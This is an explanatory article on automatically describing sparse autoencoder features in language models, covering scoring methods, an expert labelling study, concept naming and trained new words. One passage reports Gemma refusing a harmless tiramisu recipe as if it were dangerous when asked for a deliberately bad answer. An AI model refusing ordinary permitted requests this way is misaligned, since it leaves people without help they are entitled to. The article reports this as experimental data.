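ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training rewards an accurate copy $\hat{x}$ and penalises using many features at once, so typically fewer than 1% are active on any token. Researchers hope that a feature used so rarely will stand for one thing.

Reading examples for 16,384 features would take people far too long, so researchers usually have a language model describe them. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3.1 70B a set of 40 short passages in which a feature was active, with the active tokens marked, and prompted it for a brief description. A scoring model then predicts the feature's activations from the description. In *simulation*, it predicts how active the feature is on each token,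 and the score is the correlation with the real values. Two other tests need less computation because they only require yes-or-no answers. In *detection*, the scoring model predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. In *fuzzing*, it is given a passage with some tokens marked and predicts whether the feature is active on them.

These scores correlate moderately well with human ratings. When people rated how well descriptions of 81 features fitted particular passages, the rank correlation with their ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

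### One feature, two descriptions

One feature that Paulo and colleagues discuss is most active in passages about buffers. A model given only those passages described the feature as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. This description scored 74% on detection. A model given passages from the whole range of activation added "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy" to the description, and the score rose to 93%.

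Paulo and colleagues' standard test has 100 passages in which the feature is active and 100 in which it is silent. Few random passages mention buffers, so suppose that neither description raises a false alarm. The scores then imply these results:

| Description | Active passages found | Active passages missed | Silent passages right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A protective barrier | 48 | 52 | 100 | 74% |
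| A barrier, or "buff" and "Buffy" | 86 | 14 | 100 | 93% |

Both descriptions cover a passage about a buffer zone between two armies. The first does not cover a passage about a film buff, and it leaves out about half of the passages that activate the feature. Most of the examples in the second description share the letters "buff", though their meanings look unrelated. The feature may just be responding to spelling, but someone who expects a feature to have a meaning might call it muddled.

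A wider range of examples doesn't always improve the description of a feature. For a feature about food and leftovers, the strongest examples produced a description that scored 89%, while the wider range produced a vague one about prepositions and articles that scored 54%.

Feature descriptions often miss weaker activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that descriptions found only 64% of the active cases, although 85% of the cases they picked out were active. If half of the test cases were active, the 85% overstates how precise the descriptions would be in ordinary text. It would imply that they wrongly picked out about 11% of the inactive cases, and most features are active in less than 0.1% of text. For a feature that rare, a description with the same error rates would pick out at least 175 inactive passages for every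 active one.

### What a low score can mean

A low score can mean that the feature has no single meaning, that its name is wrong, or that it has a real meaning for which no word exists. Fixing the first problem requires a better autoencoder, while a wrong name can be fixed with just a new description.

Comparing a description's scores on different tests can help show what is wrong with it. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that a model described as verbs linking a subject to additional information. The description scored 90% on fuzzing but 43% on detection, which is worse than guessing. It picks out roughly the right tokens, but such verbs are so common that the description is almost useless for predicting which passages activate the feature and needs more detail.

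Other features seem meaningless only because researchers look at the input instead of the output. The text that activates one Gemma feature has no simple pattern, but turning the feature up makes the model write words associated with reputation, so a name based on that effect would fit.

A high score can also hide a failure, and this was one of the problems Kim and colleagues set out to find.

### Reading two features side by side

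DECODE is a program for inspecting features. It shows passages that activate a feature, descriptions by three language models, and the scores of those descriptions. Three experts, with one to three years of experience in the field, used it to sort Gemma's 16,384 features into five categories:

| Category | Meaning | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |
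| Well-explained | The descriptions fit the passages | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Missed syntax | The descriptions miss a pattern in the wording or spelling | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | The descriptions miss a shared topic or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Noisy activation | The passages have no coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |

Each expert settled the category of only 85 to 106 features by hand. A classifier trained on the expert's labels sorted the rest.

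One expert compared two features that point in similar directions. The first was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and the second only on "state". Each feature's description was accurate on its own, but the expert labelled the pair as incoherent splitting because the first seemed to cover every "sta" word except "state".

Such a gap would barely lower the usual scores. Suppose the description is "words beginning with 'sta'", and two of the 100 silent passages contain "state". The scorer wrongly marks the feature as active in those two and gets everything else right, for a score of 99%. Paulo and colleagues suggest a harder test, in which the silent passages are ones that activate similar features. Half of them might then contain "state", and the score would fall to 75%.

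The training method may encourage these gaps because it penalizes the autoencoder for using several features. If the "state" feature also indicates that the word begins with "sta", the autoencoder can leave the general "sta" feature off and avoid part of the penalty. Missing the word "state" is harmless, but a monitor that relied on a feature for threats could miss a whole class of threats for the same reason.

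The experts found few such pairs, but they looked only at features whose directions were fairly similar. They agreed that most failures came from noisy features. They disagreed most on missed syntax, with totals ranging from 70 to 1,187. These totals are uncertain because each expert had put only three to six features in that category by hand.

On features that two experts both labelled, kappa was between 0.48 and 0.66. The experts differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a feature well-explained rather than noisy. Judging by the numbers of labels, each pair of experts had only 16 to 25 features in common, so the kappas are rough estimates.

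Kim and colleagues also tried sorting the features by fixed cut-offs, without an expert. This identified only 10% of the noisy features and misclassified 58% of them as well-explained, while experts identified 67% to 87% in their sessions. The cut-offs did better on incoherent splitting, where they flagged features pointing in similar directions. They identified 77% of cases, compared with 23% to 44% for the experts. One author set the reference labels for all these comparisons, after consulting the reasons a language model gave for its own labels.

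The experts also saw machine suggestions, because DECODE displays the phrases on which its three describing models agree. One expert read these before looking at the passages. For one feature the suggestion was "missing", and the expert searched for that idea, found few matches and rejected the descriptions. Later the expert noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and changed the label to well-explained. The expert made the same change for two more features. The other two experts, who read the passages first, made no such changes.

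Kim and colleagues call this anchoring and recommend that people see the evidence before the suggestion. But "citation omitted" does refer to something missing, so the suggestion may have helped the expert see a real pattern. Showing experts some suggestions that belong to other features would reveal how often they find a match for a wrong suggestion.

### Would people choose the same name?

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) asked people to name each concept before seeing the machine's name for it, so that the machine's name would not influence theirs. The concepts came from tagged text rather than from an autoencoder. A language model had tagged millions of pieces of text, a program had grouped similar tags, and a language model had named each group. Merging duplicates left 33,732 concepts, which the researchers used to train a new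 language model.

For each concept, they listed the words most typical of its texts. They ranked a word $w$ by how much more common it is in texts with concept $c$ than in all texts:

$$\text{lift}(w,c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}$$

A word that makes up 0.2% of the concept's texts and 0.001% of all texts has a lift of 200.

Nine people saw only these lists, for 100 concepts. They named each list and rated from 1 to 5 whether the words formed a recognisable concept. They gave a 4 or 5 in 55% of cases and a 1 or 2 in 17%. Some of the unclear lists may have no single meaning, but others may need a reader who knows the subject.

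Eight people then rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from. Nobody rated a name they had written:

| Source of the name | Average fit, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Machine | 3.98 |
| Another person | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A different concept from the same subject area | 2.08 |

The machine names scored half a point higher than the human ones, but the machine had up to 100 tags to work from, while the people had only a list of words. Raters may also prefer a polished phrase to a volunteer's first attempt. That preference could explain the machine's lead over people, but it can't explain the whole result, because the wrong names came from the same machine and scored much lower.

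Judging by the spread of the ratings, people probably gave a 4 or 5 to about a quarter of the wrong names borrowed from similar concepts. Asking someone whether a name seems reasonable is therefore a weaker test than asking which of several names fits best. The study tested names against words from the texts, so it doesn't show that a model trained on these concepts uses them in the same way.

### Coining a word

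Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, think ordinary names mislead people even when they fit fairly well. OpenAI researchers found a unit that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". The name makes it easy for people to assume the unit responds to what they mean by sentiment. A new word, such as "sentiment-M" with an M for machine, would remind them that it may not.

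The researchers also propose teaching a model new words by adding a word to its vocabulary and training only the list of numbers that represents it. In one experiment, Gemma answered each question several times and graded its own answers. The researchers then trained a new word, "good-M", so that when asked for a good-M answer, Gemma favoured the answers it had graded highest over those it had graded lowest.

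Requests for "extremely good-M" answers then produced an average grade of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good-M". In response to one "extremely not good-M" request, Gemma refused to give a tiramisu recipe, as if it might be dangerous. Gemma often gave refusals its lowest grades, so the new word had captured part of how Gemma grades. A request for an ordinary "extremely good" answer would be a useful comparison, since the gap is small.

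Hewitt and colleagues accept that it may always be possible to describe a new concept with existing words, but they argue for new words because long descriptions are hard to use and combine. Without the word "house", for example, people would have to define a house every time they mentioned one, and they couldn't form the word "houseboat". This is a good argument for shorthand, but people who use a new word still don't know what it means until somebody finds the description.

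The model itself can sometimes supply one. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught a small Gemma model new words for seven simple concepts and asked it what they meant. A second model condensed its answers into a description. The researchers then put the description in place of the word and checked whether the model behaved the same way. A score of 0% means its ordinary behaviour and 100% means the behaviour in the training examples:

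| Concept | New word | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 105% | 110% |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103% | 32% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% |

With the new word, the model used "like" as often as it should, but the description of the word left out most of that behaviour, much as a chick sexer's account leaves out most of the skill. The description for wrong answers did better than the word, but it told the model to reply with random words or strings of characters. Gibberish counts as a wrong answer, so a description can pass this test without describing a plausible mistake.

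People would also reject some descriptions that work. The model gave "lack" as a synonym for a new word that meant a one-sentence answer. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length of its answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and also shortened the answers of a larger Google model.

All seven concepts already had ordinary names, so these experiments don't show that new words are needed. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) compared new words with plain instructions on another small model, Mistral 7B, in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*. On the same kind of scale, both scored about 95% for short answers. For answers suited to children, the plain instruction scored 86% and the new word 69%. Using both new words at once lowered the child-friendliness score to 23%, which counts against the claim that new words combine like ordinary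 ones.

The concept that Hewitt and colleagues call "likely" comes closest to a concept without a name. An answer is "likely" if a stronger model, Gemini, assigns it a higher probability than a reference answer. This definition is exact, but it doesn't describe what such an answer looks like. The small model succeeded 67% of the time with a new word for the concept, and 28% of the time when given five examples instead.

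Much of what looked like a concept without a word seems to have been a preference for short answers. The new word for "short" produced likely answers 72% of the time, more often than the word for "likely" did. Brevity is probably not the whole meaning, though. When the researchers asked for answers with numbers in them, adding the "likely" word raised the share of likely answers from 10% to 24%, although hardly any of them were short.

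Researchers could run the same check on a feature that nobody can describe. They would train a new word on answers in which the feature is active, then test whether the word activates the feature on new questions more reliably than ordinary words such as "short" do. If an ordinary word works just as well, the feature only needed a better description.
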